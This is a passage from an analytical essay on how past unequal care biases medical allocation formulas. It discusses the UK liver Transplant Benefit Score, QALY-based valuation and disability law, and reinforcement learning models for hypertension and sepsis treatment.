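Patients could also get a transplant without an offer based on the score. UK surgeons performed 6,623 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (2025). About 2,400 of the livers went to patients through offers based on the score, not counting a few months at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some of the rest went to patients whom the score had ranked too low to get an offer, because doctors could choose who received livers from donors whose hearts had stopped.

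### Waiting-list records and past allocation

The five-year limit would favour older patients even if every past patient had received equally good care. Other errors can come from how doctors allocated livers in the past.

Predicting survival without a transplant requires data on people who didn't get one. But most people on the list do get one, and they drop out of the waiting-list data on the day of the operation. Centres generally chose the patients in greatest need, so people tended to leave the data when their risk of dying was high, and the remaining data made waiting look safer than it was.

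Suppose 100 very ill and 100 moderately ill people join a list, and surgeons immediately transplant 80 of the very ill. In the next few months, 10 of the remaining 20 very ill patients die, as do 10 of the moderately ill. The records show 20 deaths among the 120 people without transplants, or 17 per cent. If nobody had received a transplant, 60 of the 200 would have died, or 30 per cent.

NHS Blood and Transplant used a standard correction, which gives extra weight to the patients who stayed on the waiting list. In this example, one in five of the very ill patients stayed on the list, so each of them counts as five people. Their ten deaths count as 50, and the estimate returns to 30 per cent. This works if the records show who was very ill. The statisticians calculated the weights from the same characteristics they used to predict survival, so the correction would miss anything else, such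 as a rapid decline that a surgeon noticed but the registration form did not record.

This error penalises a group for having received good care, unlike the error in hospital spending. If a group's sickest members received livers quickly, waiting looks safer for that group than it is, and its later members lose priority. Pneumonia patients with asthma would have lost priority in the same way.

If surgeons acted faster when younger patients were getting worse, the model would overestimate how long younger people can wait for a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that biases in the waiting-list data may make the predictions less accurate. Their results can't show how much of the difference between 263 and 861 days comes from such biases and how much from a real difference in survival.

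When the statisticians refitted the non-cancer model with newer data, hospital inpatients appeared to have about half the outpatients' risk of dying on the list, with other characteristics held equal (hazard ratio 0.55, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.97). This suggests a problem, because being ill enough to stay in hospital is unlikely to lower a patient's risk of death. A plausible explanation is that many inpatients got a liver before they could die waiting, though the interval is wide enough that chance could have contributed.

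The refitted score went into use on 4 October 2022. On 23 May 2023, after discussion by the committee that monitors the scheme, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of inpatient status to zero. If the live formula used the published estimates, the score had for more than seven months understated the need of hospital inpatients.

The same kind of error could affect an ethnic group, but it would be hard to detect in these data. The original non-cancer model used the records of only 82 Black patients, and the cancer model used 19.

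### Why cancer appeared to improve survival

The first version of the score also disadvantaged people with liver cancer, who rarely received livers through it in its first three years. Attia and others showed in 2023 that the score predicted longer survival on the waiting list for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without cancer.

The score uses separate models for patients with and without cancer. After incomplete records were excluded, the original models included 660 patients with cancer and 3,859 without. People with cancer often need a transplant because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well. Bilirubin builds up in the blood as the liver fails, and its median level was 21 micromoles per litre in patients with cancer, compared with 57 in the others.

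Each model has its own average survival curve and its own weight for each characteristic, so a patient's predicted survival can rise when their diagnosis changes to cancer and the computer switches models. The cancer model was also based on little data about people with both a tumour and a badly failing liver, since only 27 of the 660 patients were hospital inpatients and 16 needed kidney support. Its estimates for the size and number of tumours were too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

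The treatment of registration dates probably widened the gap. The models allowed the risk of death to vary by the year a patient joined the list, and anyone who joined after 2012 was scored as if they had joined in the first year of the data. For patients without cancer that was 2006, which had a higher estimated risk than any later year. For cancer patients it was 2009, when the estimated risk was about half that of 2010 and two fifths that of 2011. New patients without cancer were therefore assigned a relatively high risk of death, and new cancer patients a relatively low one. The yearly estimates for cancer were imprecise, but the choice of year mattered enough for the statisticians to change it.

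NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisers agreed in November 2019 to examine an update to the allocation score, and the update reached patients almost three years later. The statisticians extended the data to 2016, which roughly doubled the number of cancer patients in it. They grouped the registration years and assigned new patients to the latest group. They decided to keep only characteristics with a statistically significant effect. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* describes a score with 21 patient and seven donor characteristics, whereas the current policy lists 16 and six.

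For the update, the working group also had little data on survival without a transplant in years three to five, because few patients are still on the waiting list after two years. It replaced the fitted curve with one it estimated from other registries and existing data. The computer calculates each score to five decimal places, but part of the calculation depends on this estimated curve.

A single model for all patients would be one way to avoid contradictory forecasts. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* proposes such a model, a benefit score that puts both groups on the same scale. In the UK, seven patient groups were still asking in April 2025 whether the 2022 update had worked as intended for cancer patients.

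The update kept the five-year limit. Splitting the data had caused much of the cancer problem, and refitting the models could address it, but refitting could not make the score count years of life beyond the first five.

### The case for the score

Simulations run before the scheme began support it. Allen and colleagues simulated allocation for patients whose records were not used to build the models. They compared ranking patients by predicted survival on the waiting list, by predicted survival after transplant, and by the difference between the two. Ranking by the difference performed best when judged by waiting-list deaths and total years of life.

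Deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, and patients lived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplant did not worsen. Attia and colleagues also acknowledge that short-term deaths on the list fell and that death rates evened out across age groups. The scheme was fairer to older people, who had previously received a smaller share of the livers, and improved their survival.

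The improvement has not been steady. NHS Blood and Transplant found that in the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 per cent. The pandemic disrupted some of those years, so the worst results don't show that the score stopped working.

Comparing the years before and after 2018 also can't show how much of the early improvement came from the score, because the UK switched from regional to national offering at the same time. That switch could have helped very ill patients in areas that had been short of livers. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that it, or a better assessment of need, explains the fall in deaths.

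Raj and colleagues defended the score in The Lancet after criticism of its cancer forecasts. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' article, they replied that younger people with cancer have more stable livers and do poorly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. They also pointed to the fall in waiting-list deaths. Their clinical point could justify giving some cancer patients lower priority, because a transplant is less urgent when the liver is stable and less beneficial when the cancer recurs. But it does not explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical patient's record should lengthen predicted survival without a transplant.

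The lack of follow-up partly justifies the five-year limit. The statisticians extracted the original transplant data in July 2014, so nobody who received a transplant after July 2009 could have had five years of follow-up. A 20-year forecast would have depended almost entirely on assumptions. Today, the earliest patients in those data could have nearly 20 years of follow-up, which would support a longer forecast of survival with a transplant. Survival without a transplant is harder to forecast beyond five years, because most people on the waiting list have had a transplant or died by then.

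Ranking by urgency can sometimes save more patients. In the earlier example, the 65-year-old will die within a year without a liver, and the 30-year-old can wait four years. If another suitable liver arrives in ten months, giving the first one to the older patient saves both, whereas the reverse order may save only the younger. A formula based on lifetime gain would put the 30-year-old first because it doesn't account for the chance that she will receive a later offer.

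But if new patients with higher scores keep joining the list, her turn may not come before she is dangerously ill or dead. The score does not currently include time on the list, so a long wait does not itself raise her priority. The working group's two original aims also conflict here, because a death at 30 and a death at 65 count equally as waiting-list deaths but differ greatly in years of life lost.

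### The 2025 review

The age problem reached a wide audience in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions who needed a liver. She had discovered by accident that the score would determine her place on the list. Her doctors knew little about the score and could not override it, and there was no appeals process. She used an online calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team to work out how strongly age affected the score.

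NHS Blood and Transplant later began a formal review of the whole scheme. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint submission by seven patient groups, asked the organisation to reconsider the five-year limit and the weight given to age. The groups accepted that fewer people had died on the list, but they wanted the score to reflect patients' quality of life while they waited. A score that counts only survival gives a year of illness the same value as a year of good health. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, had been too ill to work by the second year.

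The review committee presented draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties, so its members stand to gain from a change. Its response to the draft, PSC Support's *NLOS*, describes these proposals:

- The new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable.
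- The measure of need should include quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD.
- Patients should have an appeals process immediately.
- Patients and doctors should have a tool for calculating priority scores.
- Cancer and other special cases should join a single system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses.

Deleting age from the formula would reduce younger patients' disadvantage, but if older patients do die sooner at the same UKELD, it would also understate their need, and deaths among older people on the list might rise again. An adjustment could instead limit the effect of age, or a longer forecast could count more of the years younger patients gain. These options would produce different rankings, and the phrase "unadjusted variable" does not specify which one to use.

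The draft acknowledges that no well-validated tool exists for comparing quality of life across patients waiting for a liver. Relentless itching and repeated infections can make life unbearable without greatly raising the risk of death, so a survival model will miss them even if it predicts many years ahead and past care was equal. To account for them, researchers would have to collect new data on symptoms, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give suffering relative to a given risk of dying.

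The committee had finished its review by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, the December and January newsletter of NHS Blood and Transplant's transplant directorate, announced that the review was moving into implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe co-wrote the Attia study, which criticised the score, and now has a leading part in replacing or repairing it. The announcement gave no date for a new formula.

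The scheme therefore entered 2026 with plans for change but the old objective still in place. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 ranks patients by the Transplant Benefit Score and lists age first among patient characteristics. PSC Support has reason to worry about delay, since it says some agreed adjustments had gone unimplemented for more than five years. It wants centres to keep choosing who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped until the new system has proved fair, because doctors have used that freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

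### Two kidney formulas in the US

In the 2000s, American planners considered allocating kidneys by a score called life years from transplant. It compared a candidate's expected lifespan after a transplant with their expected lifespan on dialysis, counting each year on dialysis as less than a full year. Younger candidates usually had more years to gain, so the score would have moved kidneys towards them. The UK's liver formula was also meant to measure extra years of life, but its five-year limit moved livers away from younger candidates.

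The planners abandoned the proposal after objections that it was too complicated and unfair to older candidates. The system that followed in 2014 makes less use of survival forecasts. Candidates in the top 20 per cent for expected survival after a transplant get priority for the 20 per cent of kidneys likely to last longest. Narayanan and colleagues note that the reform took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place.

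A lifetime horizon also gives unequal care more influence. For example, two 40-year-olds might each have less than a year to live without a transplant. With a transplant, the first can expect to live another 25 years and the second 20, because people from the second patient's area have had poorer follow-up care. A five-year score would rate them almost equally, but a lifetime score would credit the first patient with five more years of benefit, so that patient would get the organ. Extending the UK score's horizon would help younger patients, but it could also increase the effect of differences in income, disability or race.

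The Kidney Donor Profile Index rates the quality of donated kidneys, and a higher value means that a kidney is likely to fail sooner. The formula used to raise the value if the donor was Black or had hepatitis C. OPTN's *Refit Kidney Donor Profile Index without Race and Hepatitis C Virus* proposed removing both characteristics because they made kidneys from these donors appear less suitable than they were. The revised index came into use in October 2024.

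Hepatitis C is an example of how past treatment can distort such a formula. The index was originally based on transplants done before drugs could cure almost all hepatitis C infections, so it came to overstate the risk of kidneys from infected donors once those drugs arrived. The race term is harder to interpret because past differences in graft failure could reflect genetic variants that some Black donors carry, differences in the recipients' care, or both. It applied the same penalty to every Black donor's kidney. The new index does not change anyone's place on the waiting list, unlike the waiting-time corrections for Black kidney patients. OPTN expected it to reduce the number of usable kidneys that are not transplanted.

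## Quality-adjusted life years as the objective

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), unlike the UK's liver score, count a year of exhausting illness as less than a year of good health. Health economists use them to compare treatments for different diseases, and some researchers now use them as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Quality-adjusted life years account for suffering as well as length of life. Under this objective, past neglect can lower a group's score in two ways, because people who received poor care may have both fewer years ahead and a lower quality weight on each year.

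### The formula and its inputs

As in the liver score, S₁(t) and S₀(t) are the chances of being alive in year t with and without treatment. Let q₁(t) and q₀(t) be the quality weights in that year. The discounted QALYs gained are

ΔQALY = Σ [S₁(t)q₁(t) − S₀(t)q₀(t)] / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where r is the discount rate and the sum runs from now to the horizon, the last year that counts. With every weight at 1, no discounting and a five-year horizon, this is essentially the UK liver score.

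Each input can carry inequity into the result:

- Background mortality is the risk of dying from anything other than the disease under treatment. If a group gets poor care for its other illnesses, any treatment will appear to save fewer years.
- Quality weights fall with disability and chronic illness, whatever caused them.
- The treatment effect comes from trials or past records, which may include few members of a group or show what happened when they got treatment late.
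- The discount rate, often 3 per cent a year, shrinks benefits that arrive late, such as those of preventing disease in young people.
- The horizon removes everything after it, as the five-year limit did for young liver patients.

An assessment of sickle cell drugs shows how data on past care can understate a treatment's effect. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US organisation that judges whether drugs are worth their price, used insurance claims to count patients' acute pain crises. But patients manage most of these crises at home, according to *Traditional Value Assessment Methods Fail Communities of Color and Exacerbate Health Inequities*, a paper from NMQF, an advocacy group for minority patients. If only three crises in ten reach a hospital, the assessment credits a drug with only three of every ten it prevents. ICER found that all three drugs it assessed lengthened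 life but none was cost-effective in its main analysis. The drugs' prices also affect that result, so the undercount may not explain it.

NMQF also objects to the trials behind such assessments. In the data ICER used for type 2 diabetes, 7 per cent of participants were African American, compared with 16 per cent of the people who needed treatment. This underrepresentation biases the estimate only if the drug works differently in different groups, and NMQF's examples of such differences are hypothetical. But analysts rarely look for them. NMQF cites a review of cost-effectiveness studies published up to 2016, in which only 4.4 per cent of studies reported results by race or ethnicity.

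### A life saved at 50

Suppose a hospital can save only one of two 50-year-olds from an infection that would otherwise kill them both this week. One lives in a well-served district, where people of that age can expect 30 more years at an average weight of 0.85. The other lives in an under-served district, where they can expect 27 years at 0.80. Without discounting, the gains are

30 × 0.85 = 25.5 QALYs and 27 × 0.80 = 21.6 QALYs.

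The infection is equally deadly in both patients and the cure works equally well, but the patient from the under-served district ranks lower because saving them yields 3.9 fewer QALYs. Three fewer years of expected life account for 2.55 of those QALYs, and the lower quality weight on the remaining 27 years accounts for 1.35. An insurer willing to pay $100,000 per QALY would spend up to $2.16 million to save this patient and $2.55 million to save the other.

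Even with accurate forecasts, the quality-adjusted life year formula assigns less value to saving a patient who is expected to die earlier because their high blood pressure or diabetes was missed. It treats the lost years as a fact about the patient.

Discounting reduces the penalty, because the years the patient lacks are the most distant. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the gains are about 17 and 15 QALYs, and the shortfall drops from 15 to 12 per cent. With a five-year horizon it drops to 6 per cent, because both patients would live at least that long and only their quality weights differ.

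The ranking reverses when a treatment removes the cause of the deficit. Suppose the health service can open a clinic for blood pressure, diabetes and kidney disease in either district, and that residents with a clinic could expect 32 years at a quality weight of 0.90, or 28.8 QALYs. The clinic would add 3.3 QALYs per person in the well-served district and 7.2 in the under-served district, so a system that maximises QALYs would put it in the under-served district.

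Maximising QALYs therefore favours treatments that remove a disadvantage over those that leave it in place. But a system can choose the clinic only if somebody has included it among the available actions, as with prompt treatment for the rural patients in the earlier example.

### Who sets the weights

Quality weights usually come from surveys of the general public. Researchers describe a state of health with a standard questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. In one common method, respondents say how many years of full health would be as good as ten years in that state. An average answer of seven years gives a weight of 0.7.

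The survey respondents may never have experienced the health state they are judging. People who have lived with a disability for years often rate their lives higher than outsiders do. NMQF adds that the surveys draw mainly on White respondents, and that a general questionnaire can miss what matters most to people with a particular disease.

Disabled people's main objection would remain even if the weights were accurate. If someone with a lifelong disability, whose health is weighted at 0.7, catches a dangerous pneumonia, a cure that gives them another 20 years counts as 14 QALYs. The same cure counts as 20 QALYs for a person without the disability. The score is lower only because of a condition that the treatment was never meant to change.

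The formula can be rearranged to show where this happens. Leaving out discounting, the QALYs gained each year are

(S₁ − S₀)q₁ + S₀(q₁ − q₀).

The first term is the value of added life, and the second is the value of improving the years the patient would have lived anyway. The objection is to the q₁ in the first term, which makes a year of added life count for less if the patient is disabled.

This can lower a racial group's average score even if the calculation doesn't use race. NMQF reports that a quarter of African Americans have a diagnosed disability and that their chronic conditions tend to start earlier.

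### The case for QALYs

The low weight that counts against a disabled person in the pneumonia example also gives treatments for disability their value. If a year at 0.7 counted as a full year, a therapy that raised someone from 0.7 to 1 would appear to achieve nothing. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, cite a similar result proved by Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal. If extending life must have equal value in every setting, and a few standard assumptions hold, the only consistent goal is to maximise life expectancy without regard to quality.

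Health services with fixed budgets also have to compare hip replacements with cancer drugs. Without a common unit, they still have to choose what to fund, and patients may find it harder to see how officials decided.

A further defence is that QALY studies normally value a treatment for its average patient. A pneumonia drug gets one value, which applies to disabled and non-disabled people alike. This defence works reasonably well for pneumonia, but less well for a disease whose patients are nearly all disabled, because their low weights determine the average. It also fails for a personalised algorithm, which calculates a separate total for each patient and so compares disabled patients with non-disabled ones.

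QALYs may not match what people want, either. Lakdawalla and Doctor cite evidence that consumers and insurers value improvements for severely ill people more highly, whereas a standard QALY counts the same whoever receives it.

### Three alternative measures

Economists have proposed several measures that keep some credit for quality without marking down a disabled person's added years. (Equity weights, which count a disadvantaged group's gains more heavily, are a separate approach.)

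The equal value of life-years gained measure, which ICER uses, gives every added year of life a value of 1. It counts improvements in quality only during the years a patient would have lived anyway. The health years in total measure also gives every added year a value of 1, but it counts improvements in quality over the whole of the longer life. When a treatment does not lengthen life, both measures give the same result as ordinary QALYs.

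Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE) replaces each quality weight q with W(q)/W(Q), where W is the well-being a person gets from a given quality of life and Q is their quality of life before the illness. So if a treatment restores a disabled person to their usual health, each added year counts in full.

The table applies the four measures to two patients with the same illness. Each would live 10 years without treatment and 20 with it. The illness lowers quality of life by 0.1. Treatment restores it to 1 for the patient without a disability and to 0.7 for the patient with one. For simplicity, W(q) = q.

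| Measure | Value in each year | Without disability | With disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | (S₁ − S₀)q₁ + S₀(q₁ − q₀) | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| Equal value of life-years gained | (S₁ − S₀) + S₀(q₁ − q₀) | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Health years in total | (S₁ − S₀) + S₁(q₁ − q₀) | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| GRACE | [(S₁ − S₀)W(q₁) + S₀(W(q₁) − W(q₀))] / W(Q) | 11.0 | 11.4 |

All three alternatives remove the disabled patient's shortfall. GRACE gives that patient slightly more, because an improvement of 0.1 is a larger share of 0.7 than of 1.

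Lakdawalla and Doctor argue that the first two alternatives lead to inconsistent decisions as medicine improves. Suppose old care gives patients 10 years at a quality weight of 0.5, a survival drug gives them 20 years at 0.5, and a cure gives them 20 years at 1. Under equal value of life-years gained, the survival drug is worth 10 more than old care, and the cure is worth 10 more than the survival drug. These gains add up to 20, but comparing the cure directly with old care gives 15. The value of a medical advance therefore depends on which drugs came before it. Health years in total is consistent in this example but not in a similar one where a drug that improves quality arrives before one that extends life. Ordinary QALYs give the same total whichever drugs come in between.

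GRACE avoids these inconsistencies, but it requires specifying W. Lakdawalla and Doctor show that permanent disability does not affect the value of extending life if W has constant relative risk aversion. They acknowledge that GRACE can discriminate when W does not. Lakdawalla helped develop GRACE, so he is not a neutral judge of its rivals.

None of the alternatives corrects for background mortality. For the two 50-year-olds with the infection, all three can remove the effect of the lower quality weight, but they still count 30 years for one patient and 27 for the other. The under-served patient's shortfall drops from 15 per cent to 10. These measures were designed to deal with disability, and they help much less when a group's members die early.

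### Limits in US law

American law restricts some uses of QALYs but doesn't ban them. The dispute over their use goes back at least to 1992, when the federal government decided that Oregon's plan to use a cost-effectiveness standard in Medicaid would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, as NMQF recounts.

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a threshold of dollars per QALY, or a similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, to decide coverage or payment. This is narrower than the ban on all cost-effectiveness assessments that NMQF describes.

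The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate the prices of certain drugs, but Medicare must not use evidence in a way that values extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people less than extending other people's lives. This rules out weighting added years by q₁, as the standard formula does, but Medicare can still count improvements in quality of life.

A 2024 regulation under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act has a wider scope. It applies to organisations that receive federal funds, according to the National Health Law Program's *HHS Finalizes Rule to Strengthen Protections for People with Disabilities*, so it covers hospitals and state Medicaid agencies as well as federally funded insurers. According to the Hertel Report's *HHS Rule Strengthening Protections Against Disability Discrimination*, the government reasoned that value assessments help to control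 costs but may discriminate when they place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives. NAMD (2023), the association of state Medicaid directors, had told the government that the proposed version would affect how state Medicaid agencies assess value.

The regulation has since come under pressure, though mostly over provisions that do not concern value assessment. In December 2025 the health department proposed excluding some cases of gender dysphoria from its definition of disability, according to Alston & Bird's *Health Care Week in Review* (2025). In May 2026, Texas and other states were asking a federal court to find the regulation unlawful. One of their main arguments was against its protections for people at risk of entering institutions.

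The use of QALYs abroad may also influence American drug prices. Most-favoured-nation pricing ties what the US pays for a drug to what other rich countries pay, and some of those countries, including the UK, use QALYs to decide which drugs to buy. AAHD's *Week of February 24, 2026* (2026), a disability newsletter, lists a Health Affairs article that calls this the "QALY paradox".

Section 504 is the most relevant of these laws to a hospital that wants to allocate care with a QALY-based algorithm, because the two Medicare provisions concern coverage, payment and drug prices. None of these laws deals with a group's shorter life expectancy. Other civil rights laws cover race, but a formula can give a racial group fewer QALYs without using race as an input.

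### A learning system rewarded in QALYs

Blood pressure treatment suits a QALY reward because the drugs have side effects now and prevent heart attacks and strokes years later. Chen and Marrero (2026), in *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to choose these drugs for simulated patients. They based the patients on US health survey data for Black and White adults aged 50 to 54 with no history of heart attack or stroke, a group of about 16.7 million people.

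The system's description of a patient, called the state, includes age, sex, race, smoking, blood pressure, diabetes and cholesterol. It also includes one of ten health conditions, which range from healthy, through surviving a heart attack or stroke, to dead. Each simulated year, the system chooses among 21 treatments, from no drugs to five drugs at half or standard doses. The reward for the year is

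quality weight for the health condition − medication burden.

The burden is 0.001 for a half dose and 0.002 for a full dose. The full-dose burden is equivalent to losing about 18 hours of healthy life a year. The system tries to maximise the total reward over the patient's lifetime, discounted at 3 per cent a year.

#### Less treatment after a stroke

A reward like this can favour stopping treatment once a patient has had a stroke. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Policies in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, and Marrero and Yi, in *Model-Based Q-Learning with Monotone Policies for Personalized Management of Hypertension*, studied similar models. In both studies, the policy that yielded the most QALYs typically prescribed less treatment as health worsened, and for some types of patient it prescribed none after a stroke.

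To see why, suppose a full dose prevents one death a year among 5,000 patients. For a healthy person with 15 discounted QALYs ahead, the expected gain is 15/5,000, or 0.003 QALYs, which exceeds the burden of 0.002. For a stroke survivor with 8 QALYs ahead, the gain is 0.0016, so the drug is not worth taking. In reality, a stroke raises the risk of another, which makes treatment more valuable, but Garcia and colleagues explain that in their model the burden usually still outweighed the benefit.

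Marrero and Yi tried requiring that treatment never become weaker as a patient's health worsens. The requirement lowered the total by at most 0.007 QALYs, about two and a half days of healthy life. The reward is nearly the same whether stroke survivors are treated or not, so a small error in a quality weight or death rate could change which option the policy chooses. A hospital that followed the policy without this requirement would also be withholding drugs partly because stroke survivors' remaining years have a lower weight, which is close to what the Section 504 regulation is meant to prevent.

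Song and Marrero (2026), in *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, offer some protection against errors in another hypertension model. They look for sets of treatments from which doctors and patients can choose freely without losing more than 0.03 QALYs, about 11 healthy days, compared with the best plan. They found such choices for 93.6 per cent of the 32 million adults who had more than one permissible treatment. However, the guarantee covers only errors in forecasts of blood pressure and cholesterol, so it does not protect a group for whom the model uses the wrong death rates or quality weights.

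#### Do the mortality tables differ by race?

Chen and Marrero's paper lists life expectancy, deaths from heart attacks and strokes, and deaths from other causes as varying by patient, but does not make clear whether they vary by race. The national statistics it cites are available both with and without a breakdown by race. In Song and Marrero's model, mortality and life expectancy depend on age, sex and health condition but not race. Race affects the results through the equation that predicts heart attacks and strokes. Chen and Marrero may have done the same, but their model uses a different source for general mortality.

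The answer affects who gets drugs. In the simple example above, a drug is worth taking only if

yearly reduction in the risk of death > medication burden / QALYs remaining.

If race-specific tables gave Black patients a tenth fewer remaining QALYs, a drug would have to reduce their risk by 11 per cent more to be prescribed. The system would then give less preventive treatment to people who already die earlier, possibly because they received poor preventive care in the past.

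Tables based only on age and sex avoid this penalty. They would overestimate survival in a group with higher mortality, so the system might prescribe slightly more to its members than an accurate forecast would justify. For a cheap drug with mild side effects, that seems the less harmful error.

Race could still alter treatment through the equation that estimates the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which would understate the risk for any group whose heart attacks were more often missing from the records. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that racial and sex biases in risk estimates could affect their recommendations, and leave the problem to future research. Developers could test for both effects by giving the system pairs of patients who differ only in race, then changing the risk equation and the mortality tables one at a time.

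#### Aligning similar patients

Chen and Marrero were concerned that ordinary training can produce very different results for similar patients. Their method tries to bring the worse results up to the level of the best:

1. Sort the patients into low, intermediate and high-risk groups, using demographic and clinical measurements.
2. Train an ordinary system that estimates the whole range of QALYs each patient might get, with a probability for each total. In each group, the patient with the highest expected total becomes the reference.
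3. Train again, with a penalty for the difference between the two most dissimilar patients in each group.
4. After each update, compare every patient's estimate with the reference's. If they are too far apart, blend the new estimate with the patient's previous one. If no blend is close enough, set the estimate to 0.9 × the patient's previous estimate + 0.1 × the reference's.

The method left the reference patients' totals unchanged and raised the lowest ones:

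| Risk group | Highest patient, either method | Lowest patient, ordinary training | Lowest patient, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 32.35 | 29.75 | 31.82 |
| Intermediate | 26.63 | 24.46 | 26.26 |
| High | 19.78 | 17.06 | 19.37 |

Chen and Marrero present these figures as discounted QALYs, but some are impossibly high. A year of perfect health is worth at most 1, and each later year is worth 0.97 times the one before, so even someone who lived forever in perfect health would accumulate only 1/(1 − 0.97), or 33.3. A patient in their early fifties would need about 116 more years of perfect health to reach 32.35; 30 more years would yield 20. The simulation or its scale must be wrong, and the gains can't be read as years of life.

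The gains are also suspiciously large. Alignment added about 2 QALYs for the worst-off patient in each group. In Song and Marrero's model, choosing the best of the approved treatments instead of following the 2017 US guidelines adds an average of 0.072 QALYs. The two comparisons have different starting points, but blood pressure drugs alone are unlikely to explain a difference of this size.

Ordinary training is already designed to maximize each patient's total, so adding a penalty can't improve the result once that training has succeeded. Either ordinary training had not yet reached the best treatments, or alignment raised the estimates without improving anyone's health. The last step could inflate the estimates because it copies part of one patient's expected future into another's. A smoker who takes the same drugs as a non-smoker does not gain the non-smoker's life expectancy. Chen and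 Marrero describe an evaluation on 55,000 simulated patient histories, which is the right kind of test, but a simulation that implies 116 healthy years can't show which explanation is correct.

Chen and Marrero do not report results by race or sex, so it is unknown whether Black patients were among those whose totals rose. The method also compares patients only within their own risk group. If poor care has left more Black patients with uncontrolled blood pressure and diabetes, more of them will be in the high-risk group, where the reference patient's total is 19.78 rather than 32.35. Alignment would bring them closer to that lower standard and leave the gap between the groups unchanged. Chen and Marrero suggest that future versions could consider social conditions when deciding which patients are comparable.

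## Reinforcement learning from intensive care records

Chen and Marrero trained their blood pressure system on simulated patients. In intensive care, researchers usually train systems on the records of real patients, whose doctors have already made every decision. The most studied problem is sepsis, in which doctors must repeatedly decide how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

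Unequal past care causes problems for reinforcement learning even if the reward is sensible. The records may hold few examples of good treatment for some groups, so the system cannot learn how well those patients would respond to it. The usual check of a policy against old records is also least reliable when the policy would treat those patients differently than their doctors did.

### Learning a policy without trying it on patients

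Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used a design that is still typical. They took 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, and divided each record into four-hour windows. For each window they defined:

- a state of 48 numbers, including age, sex, blood pressure and laboratory results;
- an action, which is one of five levels of fluid combined with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 options;
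- a reward, which depends on what happened next.

A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. Its aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is usually about 0.99. The system estimates Q(s, a), the expected return if a patient in state s gets action a now and the best available actions afterwards. It starts with rough guesses and adjusts them until, across the records,

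Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state).

The policy then chooses the action with the highest Q. This choice can be badly wrong if doctors almost never took that action, because the records contain too little data to estimate its Q reliably. Some methods therefore exclude any action that doctors were unlikely to take in that state.

Researchers use off-policy evaluation to estimate from old records how patients would have fared under a new policy. The most common method gives extra weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. A patient's weight w is the product, over all windows, of

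(chance that the policy picks the recorded action) / (chance that doctors pick it).

If G is each patient's return and w is the patient's weight, the policy's estimated value is Σ wG / Σ w. Each weight is a product of ratios, so a few patients can end up with nearly all the weight. The effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w², is the number of equally weighted patients that would give an equally precise estimate.

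Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, report the effective sample size for a range of policies. They used 18,377 intensive care stays and kept 15 per cent of them, about 2,750, for testing. Survival earned 100 and death earned 0, so a policy's value can be read as a survival percentage. The doctors scored 94.1, and the policies scored between 90.6 and 97.6, with effective sample sizes from 2 to 431. The policy with the smallest effective sample size had an estimated survival of 96.9 per cent, which would almost halve deaths, but this estimate rests on evidence equivalent to about two patients.

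During tuning, Sun and Tang found that estimated survival was close to 100 per cent when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. Because the highest estimates were the least reliable, they set a minimum effective sample size when choosing policies.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known sepsis policy is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and others published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It was trained with a single reward at the end of each record, based on whether the patient survived for 90 days. Its developers reported that the policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatment, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses it recommended. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to a model based on the AI Clinician, cites an estimate that sepsis treatment models could cut mortality from around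 13 to around 5 per cent.

The finding about matching doses is weaker than it sounds, because agreement with a policy can be correlated with survival even if the policy's advice is useless. Suppose a policy recommends modest doses for nearly everyone. Doctors give high doses to patients who are deteriorating, sometimes because of signs that are not in the record. Those patients' doses are far from the recommendation and more of them die, but the doses may not be the reason.

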